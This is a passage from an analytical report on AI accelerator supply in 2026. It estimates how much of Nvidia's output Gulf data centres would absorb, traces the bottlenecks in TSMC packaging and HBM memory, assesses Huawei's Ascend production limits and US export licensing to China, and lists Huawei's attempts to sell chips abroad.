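Sovereign wealth makes that sum less of an obstacle in the Gulf than elsewhere. Nvidia has started guaranteeing minimum revenue to some smaller cloud companies so that lenders will finance them, and it takes a share of their rental income in return. A state-backed buyer such as G42 needs skills more than it needs help with financing. Huang said most companies are unable or unwilling to assemble an AI data centre from separate parts, and Nvidia sells them a complete design called DSX along with the hardware.

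Operators still depend on US suppliers after the racks are running. Their customers' programs use CUDA, Nvidia's software, and get faster as Nvidia updates it. If 1 percent of the accelerators in a one-gigawatt data center failed each year, the operator would also need about 5,000 replacements annually, which would have to come through the same supply chain and meet the same US export rules.

| Step | Main companies | Main locations | Capacity or waiting time in 2026 |
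|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | United States | New generation about once a year |
| Processor fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | Three months or more per wafer; 3-nanometre capacity short |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan | Much of 2027 capacity allocated by August 2026 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | 130,000 wafers a month by year-end; seven to nine months for new equipment |
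| Rack assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan, Mexico, United States | No reliable total |
| Installation | Site operator, with Nvidia's support | The Gulf | One to two months for experienced operators' first systems |
| Site and power | Site operator and utilities | The Gulf | Often two to three years |

### Nvidia's output and the share one Gulf gigawatt would take

Nvidia reports its sales in dollars, but Kress also gave investors a way to convert them into electricity. Each gigawatt of data centre brings Nvidia about $25 billion in revenue with Blackwell systems and $40 billion with Rubin. So:

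Gigawatts sold = Blackwell revenue ÷ $25 billion + Rubin revenue ÷ $40 billion

Nvidia reported revenue of $81.6 billion, $96.2 billion and $115.8 billion for the first three quarters of its 2027 financial year, which runs to the end of January 2027. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of the third-quarter revenue. The company expects about $130 billion in the fourth quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The table is based on data centres keeping their 93 percent share of revenue that quarter.

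| Quarter of fiscal 2027 | Data-centre revenue | Of which Rubin | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2026 | About $75 billion | None | 3.0 |
| May–July 2026 | $89 billion | None | 3.6 |
| August–October 2026 | $107.6 billion | About $20 billion | 4.0 |
| November 2026–January 2027 (forecast) | About $121 billion | Between $20 billion and all of it | 3.0–4.5 |
| Year | About $393 billion | | 13.6–15.1 |

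By this estimate, one gigawatt of AI computing in the Gulf would take about 7 percent of Nvidia's output for the year, or less than four weeks of production.

The number of chips is harder to estimate. Kress said a 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio could hold about 1.5 million GPUs, or 353,000 per gigawatt. The calculation for GB300s, which counted only IT power, gave up to 533,000 per gigawatt. These figures imply that Nvidia produces 5 to 8 million accelerators a year. The 500,000 a year that Washington reportedly discussed for the UAE would be 6 to 10 percent of that output, and a 35,000-chip allowance would be around half of 1 percent.

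These figures could be too low or too high. Kress's revenue per gigawatt assumes that customers also buy their networking equipment and other processors from Nvidia. Many large cloud companies use some of their own equipment, so they spend less on Nvidia products per gigawatt, and Nvidia's chips fill more gigawatts than the table shows. But some of the revenue comes from processors and network gear that Nvidia sells separately for sites that already have accelerators, which would make the figures too high.

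Nvidia's revenue will grow faster than the number of gigawatts its systems can fill. In November Nvidia raised its revenue growth forecast for the next financial year from about 70 percent to about 75 percent, which implies total revenue of roughly $740 billion. If data centres again account for 93 percent of revenue, and all of those sales are Rubin systems, those systems would fill about 17 gigawatts, only 14 to 26 percent more than this year. Continued Blackwell sales would raise the figure, and higher prices would lower it. Rubin systems do far more computing per gigawatt, but Nvidia's capacity to fill the gigawatts that governments have promised is growing slowly.

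### Whether a chip for the Gulf is one fewer for the United States

A data centre needs chips and a powered building, and whichever is scarcer sets the limit:

Working capacity = the smaller of (chips available, powered sites available)

Suppose American companies have powered data centers for 10 gigawatts of chips but only 9 gigawatts of chips. If Nvidia sends one of those 9 gigawatts to Abu Dhabi, the companies can run only 8 at home. If they instead have 10 gigawatts of chips but power for only 9, sending one gigawatt to Abu Dhabi doesn't reduce what they can run at home, because those chips would have sat in storage.

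Nvidia's statements mostly fit the case where chips are scarce. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts implied sales would double in the next financial year, but that supply would allow growth of only 70 percent. Even with the newer forecast of 75 percent, the gap is worth about $100 billion in data-centre sales, or 2.5 gigawatts of Rubin systems. One gigawatt delivered to the Gulf that year would equal two-fifths of the shortfall. Kress also expected sales to the largest cloud companies to speed up as Rubin supply grew, which suggests that at least some of them had buildings waiting for chips. Nvidia has a reason to emphasise unmet demand to investors, but its suppliers describe the same shortages, and it has made hundreds of billions of dollars in purchase commitments.

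Sites also appear to be in short supply. The largest cloud companies are renting capacity from smaller ones to add to what they can build. Nvidia has secured land, power and building shells at the Ohio site, which OpenAI will use. A chip company would have little reason to do that if its customers could find enough powered buildings themselves.

Both shortages are real, and they affect different companies at different times. At a press session in Berlin in October 2026, the analyst Nick Patience asked Huang about Europe's energy problems. Huang replied that if one site is late, Nvidia sends the computing hardware to another. A Gulf site with power and cooling ready could therefore receive chips that a delayed American project cannot use, but a delayed site in Abu Dhabi could lose its chips to one in Ohio. Patience found this an odd argument to make to governments that want AI sovereignty,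 since it leaves Nvidia to decide where the chips go.

Most chips delivered to the Gulf before early 2028 would probably otherwise have gone to other buyers, who will have to wait longer. Those buyers could be in Japan or India rather than the United States. About half of Nvidia's data-centre business comes from outside the largest cloud companies, and its sales to national AI projects more than tripled in a year.

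American companies may also use the chips in the Gulf themselves. Under the preliminary UAE terms, four-fifths of the annual supply was intended for them. In those cases, fewer chips are in the United States, but American companies have as many as before. The chips' location matters for physical security and jobs, but much less for an American AI developer that needs computing time.

The trade-off should weaken over several years, because large orders give TSMC and the memory makers reason to expand. Some of the extra capacity in 2029 may exist because Gulf buyers committed money in 2026. That money can't help much in 2027, when most of the memory already has a buyer.

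### Whether other American suppliers ease the queue

AMD is the most direct alternative to Nvidia, and its accelerators already run in Saudi Arabia. They depend on TSMC for processors and packaging, and on the same three companies as Nvidia's for HBM. Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS capacity to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). Nvidia could still receive more wafers. For instance, if its share fell from 60 to 55 percent while monthly capacity grew from 130,000 wafers to 200,000, its supply would rise from 78,000 to 110,000. Ordering from AMD gives a Gulf buyer bargaining power and a second source of support, but it adds few accelerators to the global supply because both companies rely on the same suppliers.

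Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, has obtained more of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity, Chen reports. Amazon uses its chips mainly in its own cloud, so a Gulf customer would normally rent them rather than buy them. Amazon also still relies on Nvidia. In August its cloud business, AWS, agreed to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028, enough for roughly four to six gigawatts of computing capacity.

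Groq's chips keep a model's numbers in memory on the processor itself, so they don't need HBM and can generate text very quickly. In principle, this could let them avoid the worst supply bottleneck. But Groq has partnered with Nvidia since 2025, and Nvidia now sells Groq racks to supplement its own. The Groq racks suit services whose customers will pay extra for speed. Huang said they handle much less total work and cost more per token, and that the vast majority of data centres would use only Rubin.

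Qualcomm also avoids HBM. Its AI200, which it announced in October 2025 with Humain as the first customer, uses the low-power DRAM found in phones. This memory is slower than HBM, but a card can hold a lot of it. The chip is for inference only. Qualcomm may not have to wait for HBM, but it still has to buy DRAM from an industry that has sold much of its output in advance. Of the four suppliers, Groq and Qualcomm do the most per chip to ease supply constraints, but neither has shown that it can deliver enough chips for a gigawatt of computing.

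### Dependence on Taiwan and South Korea

A Gulf state that buys American chips depends on Taiwan for processors, packaging and much of the server assembly, and on South Korea for most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Micron is American, but it has made most of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan. AMD and Amazon also depend on Taiwan and South Korea.

TSMC also has factories in Arizona, but some wafers made there may still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, according to AsiaAI.FYI. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) describes work moving to other foundries, testing companies and overseas plants as TSMC runs short of capacity. So far this is mostly overflow, and TSMC's own expansion plans are larger than anything its potential substitutes offer.

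A blockade of Taiwan or a war in Korea would halt new accelerator deliveries to both Abu Dhabi and Ohio, but accelerators already installed would keep working. Gulf governments therefore have a reason to take delivery early, even at 2027 prices and even though better chips are always about a year away.

### Nvidia's change of leadership

Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that Huang had resigned that day. Analysts did not expect its Gulf contracts to collapse. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the deals with G42 and Humain rest on agreements between governments and that the relationship with Nvidia is now institutional, though he thought it would lose momentum without Huang. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its existing contracts, check more carefully who uses the chips, and announce fewer large new deals. He thought Huang's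 own relationships with Gulf leaders would be hard to replace quickly.

Nvidia's supply agreements give some support to this calm view. Kress said in November that they run to the end of the decade, so the supply of chips for existing Gulf orders does not depend on who runs the company. Permission to export them could be more vulnerable. Patience described Huang as Nvidia's main channel to Washington, and Hancock reports that Gulf governments' more immediate worry was that the upheaval would make US officials slower to approve further sales.

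## How many AI chips China can make

Nvidia makes enough chips to fill a one-gigawatt data center in less than four weeks. Filling it with Huawei's Ascend 950DT instead would take about 560,000 chips, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make only 320,000 of those in 2026. Production should be higher in 2027, because the 950DT doesn't come out until late 2026. But even if Huawei made 950DTs at the 2026 rate for all Ascend models combined, 1.5 million a year, it would need four and a half months to make 560,000.

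Other Chinese companies make accelerators. The best known, Cambricon, shipped an estimated 142,000 in 2025, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). Epoch attributes about 80 percent of China's AI computing output to Huawei, so the national total depends mainly on Huawei's supply of processors, memory and packaging.

### Processors from SMIC

A foundry prints circuits onto a silicon wafer with light, then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which US and allied export controls keep out of China. SMIC, Huawei's foundry, uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and splits each dense pattern into several coarser exposures. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* compares this method, called multipatterning, to overlaying several simple stencils to make a detailed picture. SMIC used multipatterning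 to reach the 7-nanometre class in 2022, further than most experts had thought possible. But each extra exposure takes machine time and adds another chance of error.

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should increase density by about 20 percent, but TSMC is improving too, and Epoch AI expects it to keep a twofold lead through 2030.

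SMIC also loses more of what it prints. In July 2025 Epoch AI put its 7-nanometre yield below 50 percent, against 90 percent at TSMC. Yield depends heavily on the size of the die, because defects land on a wafer more or less at random and a large die is more likely to catch one:

Share of dies that work = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of those dies work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work on the same production line. This probably explains why the Ascend 950 has two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while its predecessor, the 910C, has two of about 665. At the phone chip's defect rate, 18 percent of the larger dies would work, compared with 35 percent of the smaller ones. About 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get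 more than three times as many working dies from each wafer. In exchange, Huawei accepted less arithmetic power in the 950 than in the 910C.

At that illustrative yield, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch's 2026 estimate would need roughly 4,400 SMIC wafers a month, allowing for some packaging losses. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, should be putting 30,000 wafers a month into high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the end of 2026, which is still too few. A shortage of processor wafers is therefore probably not what limits Huawei's output this year, though SMIC has other customers and its real yield on Ascend dies could be worse.

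Chinese EUV machines would change this. CSIS relayed a report that Huawei was testing a prototype and hoped for volume manufacturing by 2027, but Epoch AI, in a newer study, does not expect the machines to matter until after 2030.

### The dies from Taiwan

SMIC may have made few of the Huawei Ascend chips now in use. In 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through the Chinese firm Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. McGuire estimates that Huawei obtained nearly 3 million dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and says it complied with the rules.

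Huawei's stock of three million TSMC dies could have supplied all the Ascend 910-series chips in Epoch's estimates for late 2024 through the end of 2026. Those estimates include about 300,000 910Bs, with one processor die each, and 1.04 million 910Cs, with two, for a total of 2.4 million dies. If a fifth of packages fail, as Epoch assumes, Huawei would have used about 3 million. This match fits McGuire's suspicion that SMIC had made few or none of the 910 series, though it is weak evidence because both estimates are rough. It also makes the 950 the first real test of whether SMIC can make millions of accelerator dies.

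### Memory

Chinese firms also stockpiled foreign HBM. They bought about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each in the months before US controls on HBM took effect around the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates how much of this was left by the start of 2026:

1. Huawei received 80 percent, or 10.4 million stacks.
2. The 910Bs and 910Cs it made up to the end of 2025 contain about 6.1 million stacks. With a fifth of packages failing, Huawei used 7.6 million.
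3. The remaining 2.8 million stacks, at eight per chip and the same failure rate, are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

Smuggled memory may have extended the stockpile further. Epoch estimated the amount from the published monthly revenue of two distributors that allegedly send Samsung HBM to China, counting anything above their normal sales as smuggling and converting it to memory at $15 a gigabyte. This adds 150,000 chips to its estimate, bringing the 2026 total for the 910C to 430,000, though Epoch calls this part highly speculative. With or without the smuggled memory, it expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

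| Chip, 2026 | Units | Memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory, probably not HBM | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | About 870,000 (Epoch AI's own total is 880,000) |

Only about 14 percent of this computing power uses Chinese HBM. Huawei markets the 950DT's memory under its own brand, and The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) lists in-house memory among its advances. But Epoch assumes the supply comes from CXMT and a smaller manufacturer, XMC.

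CXMT was using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects that to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Those are year-end rates, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator. Most of the chips Huawei finishes in 2026 will therefore contain memory that CXMT started making when its capacity was much lower. Accounting for the gradual growth in capacity and the five-month delay cuts Epoch's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three-quarters.

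In August 2026 CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation of memory in Nvidia's GB300, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reported that by late October CXMT planned to begin regular production within two months, although only 20 to 30 percent of its chips worked, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix. At those yields, CXMT needs 2.3 to 3.5 times as many wafers as SK Hynix to produce the same amount of usable memory. It had also delayed the older HBM3 to the second half of 2026, according to Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. The 950DT needs HBM3 or better, so Epoch's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM now looks optimistic for 2026.

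Huawei also faces competition for CXMT's memory. Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon are both testing CXMT's HBM3E. ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT, Cunningham reports, and wafers used for ordinary memory can't be used for HBM. Epoch projects that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028.

### Packaging

China is stronger in packaging than in the other steps. Foreign chip companies have sent assembly work there for decades, and Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have built up expertise and capacity. For now, Huawei is more likely to run short of memory than of packaging lines.

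That could change, because Huawei's plans depend heavily on bigger packages. It has promised to double performance with each generation, which means a fourfold gain between the 950 and the Ascend 970 due in late 2028. If SMIC's process improves density by only 20 percent over that time, the remaining 3.3-fold gain must come mostly from putting more silicon in each package. Larger packages fail more often, and each failure wastes more good dies and scarce memory.

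Huawei has also brought forward its next chip. In September 2026 its rotating chairman, David Wang, said that the Ascend 960DT would arrive in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT is three quarters ahead of schedule. Huawei admitted at the same event that supply can't keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). Launching early gives customers a better chip but doesn't increase the supply of memory for it.

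The table shows what most limits China's chip production in each year. The 2024 entry is inferred from foreign HBM still being on sale for most of that year, and the later entries follow Epoch's modelling.

| Year | Tightest link | What eased it or could ease it |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Processor dies | TSMC dies bought through Sophgo |
| 2025 | HBM | The foreign stockpile |
| 2026 | HBM | The last of the stockpile; a chip designed without HBM |
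| 2027 | HBM | CXMT's expansion, if yields improve |
| 2028 | HBM and performance per chip, about equally | Larger packages |
| 2029–2030 | Performance per chip, and possibly SMIC's wafers | Stacked processor dies, from 2030 |

### How far behind Nvidia

Epoch estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei's 880,000 H100e is less than 4 percent of that, and at most 6 percent across Epoch's uncertainty ranges.

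To find out what Huawei could sustain once the stockpile is gone, Epoch AI modelled its output from Chinese HBM alone. The model begins with the wafers each company's memory suppliers devote to HBM, removes the share that fails, divides what is left by the memory in each chip, and multiplies the number of chips by their speed. The gap between the companies is then a product of two numbers:

Gap in computing output = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing per gigabyte of HBM

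For 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 197

For 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 99

In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei. CXMT's growth cuts that to 11 times by 2028. Over the same two years, though, Nvidia moves to Rubin and Rubin Ultra, which do far more computation per gigabyte of HBM, and its advantage over Huawei on that measure grows from nearly 3 times to 9. As a result, Huawei's output in 2028 is still only about 1 percent of Nvidia's, or just under 1 million H100e.

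Smuggling HBM wouldn't let Huawei match Nvidia's output. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provided in 2028, it would have about as much memory as Nvidia. But Nvidia would still get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so Huawei would make only 11 percent of Nvidia's output, or about 11 million H100e. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte, and Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

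The 9 is the less certain of the two numbers because Nvidia has not settled how much memory Rubin Ultra will carry. Early reports put it at about 1,000 gigabytes. More recent ones mention as little as 192 because HBM is scarce, and Epoch assumes 256. If Nvidia returned to 1,000 gigabytes, the same HBM supply would be enough for only a quarter as many chips, and the overall gap would shrink to about 25 times, close to the bottom of Epoch's range (a little over 20).

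Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which matters most for generating text. On that measure, its output of chips with Chinese-made HBM rises from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028.

The model may also undercount Huawei's output because it excludes chips without HBM, which make up half of Huawei's units in 2026. Epoch left them out because the roadmap it studied gave no sign that Huawei would continue them. Wang announced the 960PR after that study. Its name suggests a successor to the 950PR, probably with slower memory again. If Huawei made between 750,000 and 1.5 million of them in 2028 at twice the speed of the 950PR, they would add roughly 0.8 to 1.5 million H100e. That would at least nearly double Huawei's total, raising it to 2 percent of Nvidia's or slightly more.

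### Earlier estimates

McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 by a simpler method, multiplying each company's published chip specifications by assumed production.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
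| Huawei's share of Nvidia's computing output, aggressive case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the median case, Huawei's share is under 3 percent in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027. McGuire added that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia.

McGuire underestimated how many chips Huawei would make. Epoch now thinks Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025, which was McGuire's aggressive case, and Epoch's figure of 1.5 million for 2026 is halfway between his two scenarios. His conclusion still holds because Nvidia's chips improved so quickly in the meantime.

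The US government's forecast was less accurate. In June 2025 the Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of Epoch's later estimate. SemiAnalysis had made a similar forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, with HBM as the limit. The department may have meant only what China could make by itself. Huawei's 2025 chips relied heavily on Taiwanese dies and Korean memory, and without those, 200,000 might have been close. But Huawei could also sell chips with foreign parts, so 200,000 was much too low as a forecast of how many it would have available to sell.

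CSIS, by contrast, projected too many chips. Using SemiAnalysis data, it projected 1.9 million Huawei Ascend chips for 2024 and 2025 combined, but Epoch's figures for the two years add up to about 1 million.

### Evidence that China is doing better

The main evidence against these low estimates is what Chinese companies have done with Ascends. Wang said in September that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that join many accelerators, to over 370 customers. He didn't give their size, but if they were all CloudMatrix 384s, they would contain about 384,000 chips, well within Epoch's production estimates. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which matches Epoch's estimate based on memory supplies.

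In a transcript that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent in performance to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. He mentioned the Ascend 950 by name.

Cunningham tested that four-to-one ratio and found it reasonable for inference. In his model, one GB300 generates about three times as much text as a 950DT and uses roughly the same energy per token. For training, he estimates that Nvidia's advantage is eight to ten times. Sixteen thousand Ascend chips could plausibly serve all of DeepSeek's paying customers, who use an estimated 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, and could also do much of the later-stage training. Huawei and DeepSeek have said that the V4 model works on Ascend systems, but neither has shown that V4 was initially trained on them.

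Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, went further. It says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham checked whether this was possible with a standard approximation:

Training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

LongCat uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, so training took about 10²⁵ operations. Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800, which rules out the 910C and the 950 and points to the older 910B or something similar. Training on 50,000 of those chips would take about 33 days. Meituan's account is consistent, and it shows that Chinese hardware can train a large model.

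None of this raises the estimate of how many chips China makes. If anything, it suggests that chips are scarce, because DeepSeek, one of Huawei's most prominent customers, had a supply equal to only about 1 percent of a year's production. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days to train a model the size of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese system, while 50,000 GB300s could in theory do it in five. He also estimates that a whole development programme would use 50,000 to 100,000 Ascends for much of a year. Every Chinese developer that succeeds with Ascends is likely to want more of them, which would leave fewer for export.

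### Demand at home

US export records are the best public measure of Chinese demand. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied for US permission to ship more than 3.4 million accelerators to China, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The main Nvidia chip was the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but more and faster memory. If each accelerator counts as about 1 H100e, the applications cover nearly four times the computing power Huawei will produce in all of 2026.

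Applications are not orders, and companies that expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need. But other evidence also suggests that China is short of AI chips. Huawei says it can't meet demand. China legally imported roughly 1 million Nvidia accelerators in 2024, by Epoch AI's count, while Huawei made 200,000. Chinese cloud companies invest about a seventh as much in AI data centres as American ones do, which McGuire attributes mainly to a lack of chips.

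### American chips for China

China could in principle cover the shortage by buying American chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that Washington would refuse H200 exports to China. Officials now judge applications case by case if the chip's "total processing performance" is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6.5 trillion bytes a second. Total processing performance is peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H200 qualifies, with a score of about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800, but the GB300 scores at least 40,000 and does not.

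The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not make American customers wait longer or take foundry capacity from them. A US laboratory must test each shipment. Total sales of a product to China can't exceed half of its US sales.

Under the new policy, the Commerce Department granted licences for the sale of 879,868 chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026 (Arab News, *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports*, 2026). Almost 580,000 of the chips are Nvidia's (Political Wire, *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China*, 2026, citing the Washington Post), which is nearly the same as Huawei's entire 2026 output in H100e. Full delivery would add roughly as much computing power as China gains from Huawei this year.

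Very few of the AI chips approved for China have arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records are labeled "Approved, not shipped". In July, the Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. Several large internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the chips.

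Either the US or Chinese government could close this route. About 272,000 of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military ties. Forkast describes a bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, that would give Congress 30 days to block individual licences. Beijing refused an earlier, weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, a refusal McGuire considers a bargaining tactic.

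Chinese companies can also rent American chips. US rules let them use these chips through foreign cloud services even when they can't own them. No reliable total exists for how much they rent. Renting helps a developer such as ByteDance train models, but it gives China no hardware to resell.

### What China could export

Only Chinese-made chips are realistically available for a Chinese data centre in the Gulf. Under the January rule, Washington still presumes refusal when a company headquartered in China wants American chips for a site abroad. Imported and rented computing matters indirectly, by letting Chinese customers do without some Ascends:

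Exportable surplus = Chinese output + imported and rented computing − home demand

If Huawei accounts for 80 percent of Chinese production, China will make about 1.1 million H100e in 2026. Known H200 deliveries add tens of thousands. Applications for 3.4 million chips imply a shortage of more than 2 million H100e, before counting rentals. Chinese output would cover real demand only if that demand were about a third of what the applications suggest. Even if every approved American chip arrived, the total would be about 2 million, well short of the amount applied for.

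However, Beijing might consider a foothold in the Gulf worth exporting chips that Chinese companies want. A 50-megawatt site would take about 28,000 Ascend 950DTs, or 9 percent of the 2026 supply. That is feasible, though it would leave fewer chips for Chinese companies. Matching the arithmetic speed of the 35,000 GB300s that G42 may buy would take about 175,000 950DTs, more than half the year's supply, although 70,000 would match their memory bandwidth. A one-gigawatt site is out of reach this year because it would take more than the entire supply. Huawei could offer the more plentiful 950PR, but that chip is mainly good for processing prompts.

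### Forecasts to 2031

Huawei's output may stall in 2027. Stockpiled foreign memory supplied 280,000 of its 2026 chips, and CXMT has to replace that memory before it can increase Huawei's output. After that, growth depends mostly on how fast China can build memory plants.

Epoch AI considered a deliberately optimistic scenario for Chinese production in 2030. In it, China starts 2 million memory wafers a month, well above outside estimates of 1.4 million, and uses 30 percent of them for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). That would be 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times the figure of about 33,000 for the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, or 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

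| Year | Huawei's expected output | Compared with Nvidia | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 880,000 H100e | Under 4% | How much CXMT memory arrives in time |
| 2027 | No firm figure; flat or lower is possible | Around 1% from Chinese HBM alone | CXMT's yield; smuggling |
| 2028 | Just under 1 million H100e from Chinese HBM; perhaps 2 to 2.5 million with non-HBM chips | 1–2.5% | Rubin Ultra's memory; Huawei's use of slower memory |
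| 2030 | 12–18 million H100e in the optimistic scenario | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output | Memory plants; SMIC's wafer capacity |
| 2031 | No output estimate | Unknown | Whether stacked processors work at scale |

In the 2030 scenario, China would still be far behind the United States, but it could supply a large foreign site, such as one in the Gulf, without leaving its own companies short of chips. Epoch assumes a chip worth about 4 H100e, so Huawei would be making roughly 3 to 4.5 million of them. A tenth of those, 300,000 to 450,000 chips, would use about 0.6 to 1.35 gigawatts if each needed 2 to 3 kilowatts. Supplying such a site looks unlikely before about 2029 on any of these estimates.

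Beyond 2030, Huawei is betting on LogicFolding, its name for stacking one processor die on top of another. By 2031 it aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process with two layers made on much older equipment. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool. With a 70 percent yield per die, about half of two-layer stacks would work. For 800-square-millimetre accelerator dies with a 12 percent yield, between 1 and 2 percent of stacks would work, before counting any failures in joining the dies. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030, while Nvidia is expected to stack denser dies in 2028.

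Export controls could move these forecasts in either direction. The US does not restrict exports of most machines that bond dies together, and Chinese buyers accounted for 45 percent of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch manufacturer, in the last quarter of 2025. Tighter rules on those machines would slow LogicFolding, and tighter rules on memory equipment would hurt sooner. If Washington instead let China buy H200s in large numbers, China would gain computing power much faster than CXMT could provide it. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in one year would provide more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies with that many Nvidia chips would need far fewer Ascends, which would leave Huawei more to sell abroad.

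## China's attempts to sell AI computing abroad

Huawei has been offering Ascend accelerators to foreign buyers since 2025, but by September 2026 it had no confirmed sale. The offers give some idea of how many chips it was willing to sell abroad, which can't be inferred from production estimates. No reported offer exceeded a few thousand chips, while a data center with a gigawatt of IT power would need about 560,000 Ascend 950DTs.

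| Date | Possible buyer | Chips | Terms | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Gulf and Southeast Asian countries | A few thousand at most, of Huawei's second-best model | Not public | No known sale |
| 2025 | Malaysia | 3,000 Ascends by 2026, for a national AI system | Not public | Government quickly distanced itself |
| June 2026 | Huawei's own cloud in Latin America | Ascend 950, number unknown | Huawei would run the chips and rent out time on them | Under study |
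| August 2026 | Egypt | 1,408 Ascend 950s, plus 600 950s or 910Bs | 12-month build | No decision announced |
| September 2026 | Malaysia | Ascend 910C, number unknown | Part of a $494 million programme | No contract |

### Offers in the Gulf, Malaysia and Latin America

*Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei offered a couple of thousand processors to buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia in 2025. The company offered only its second-best model, presumably the 910B, because it was making too few of the better 910C. An Arabic version of Bloomberg's reporting in Al-Eqtisadiah puts the offers at a few thousand chips and says Bloomberg saw no sign at the time that Huawei had exported any.

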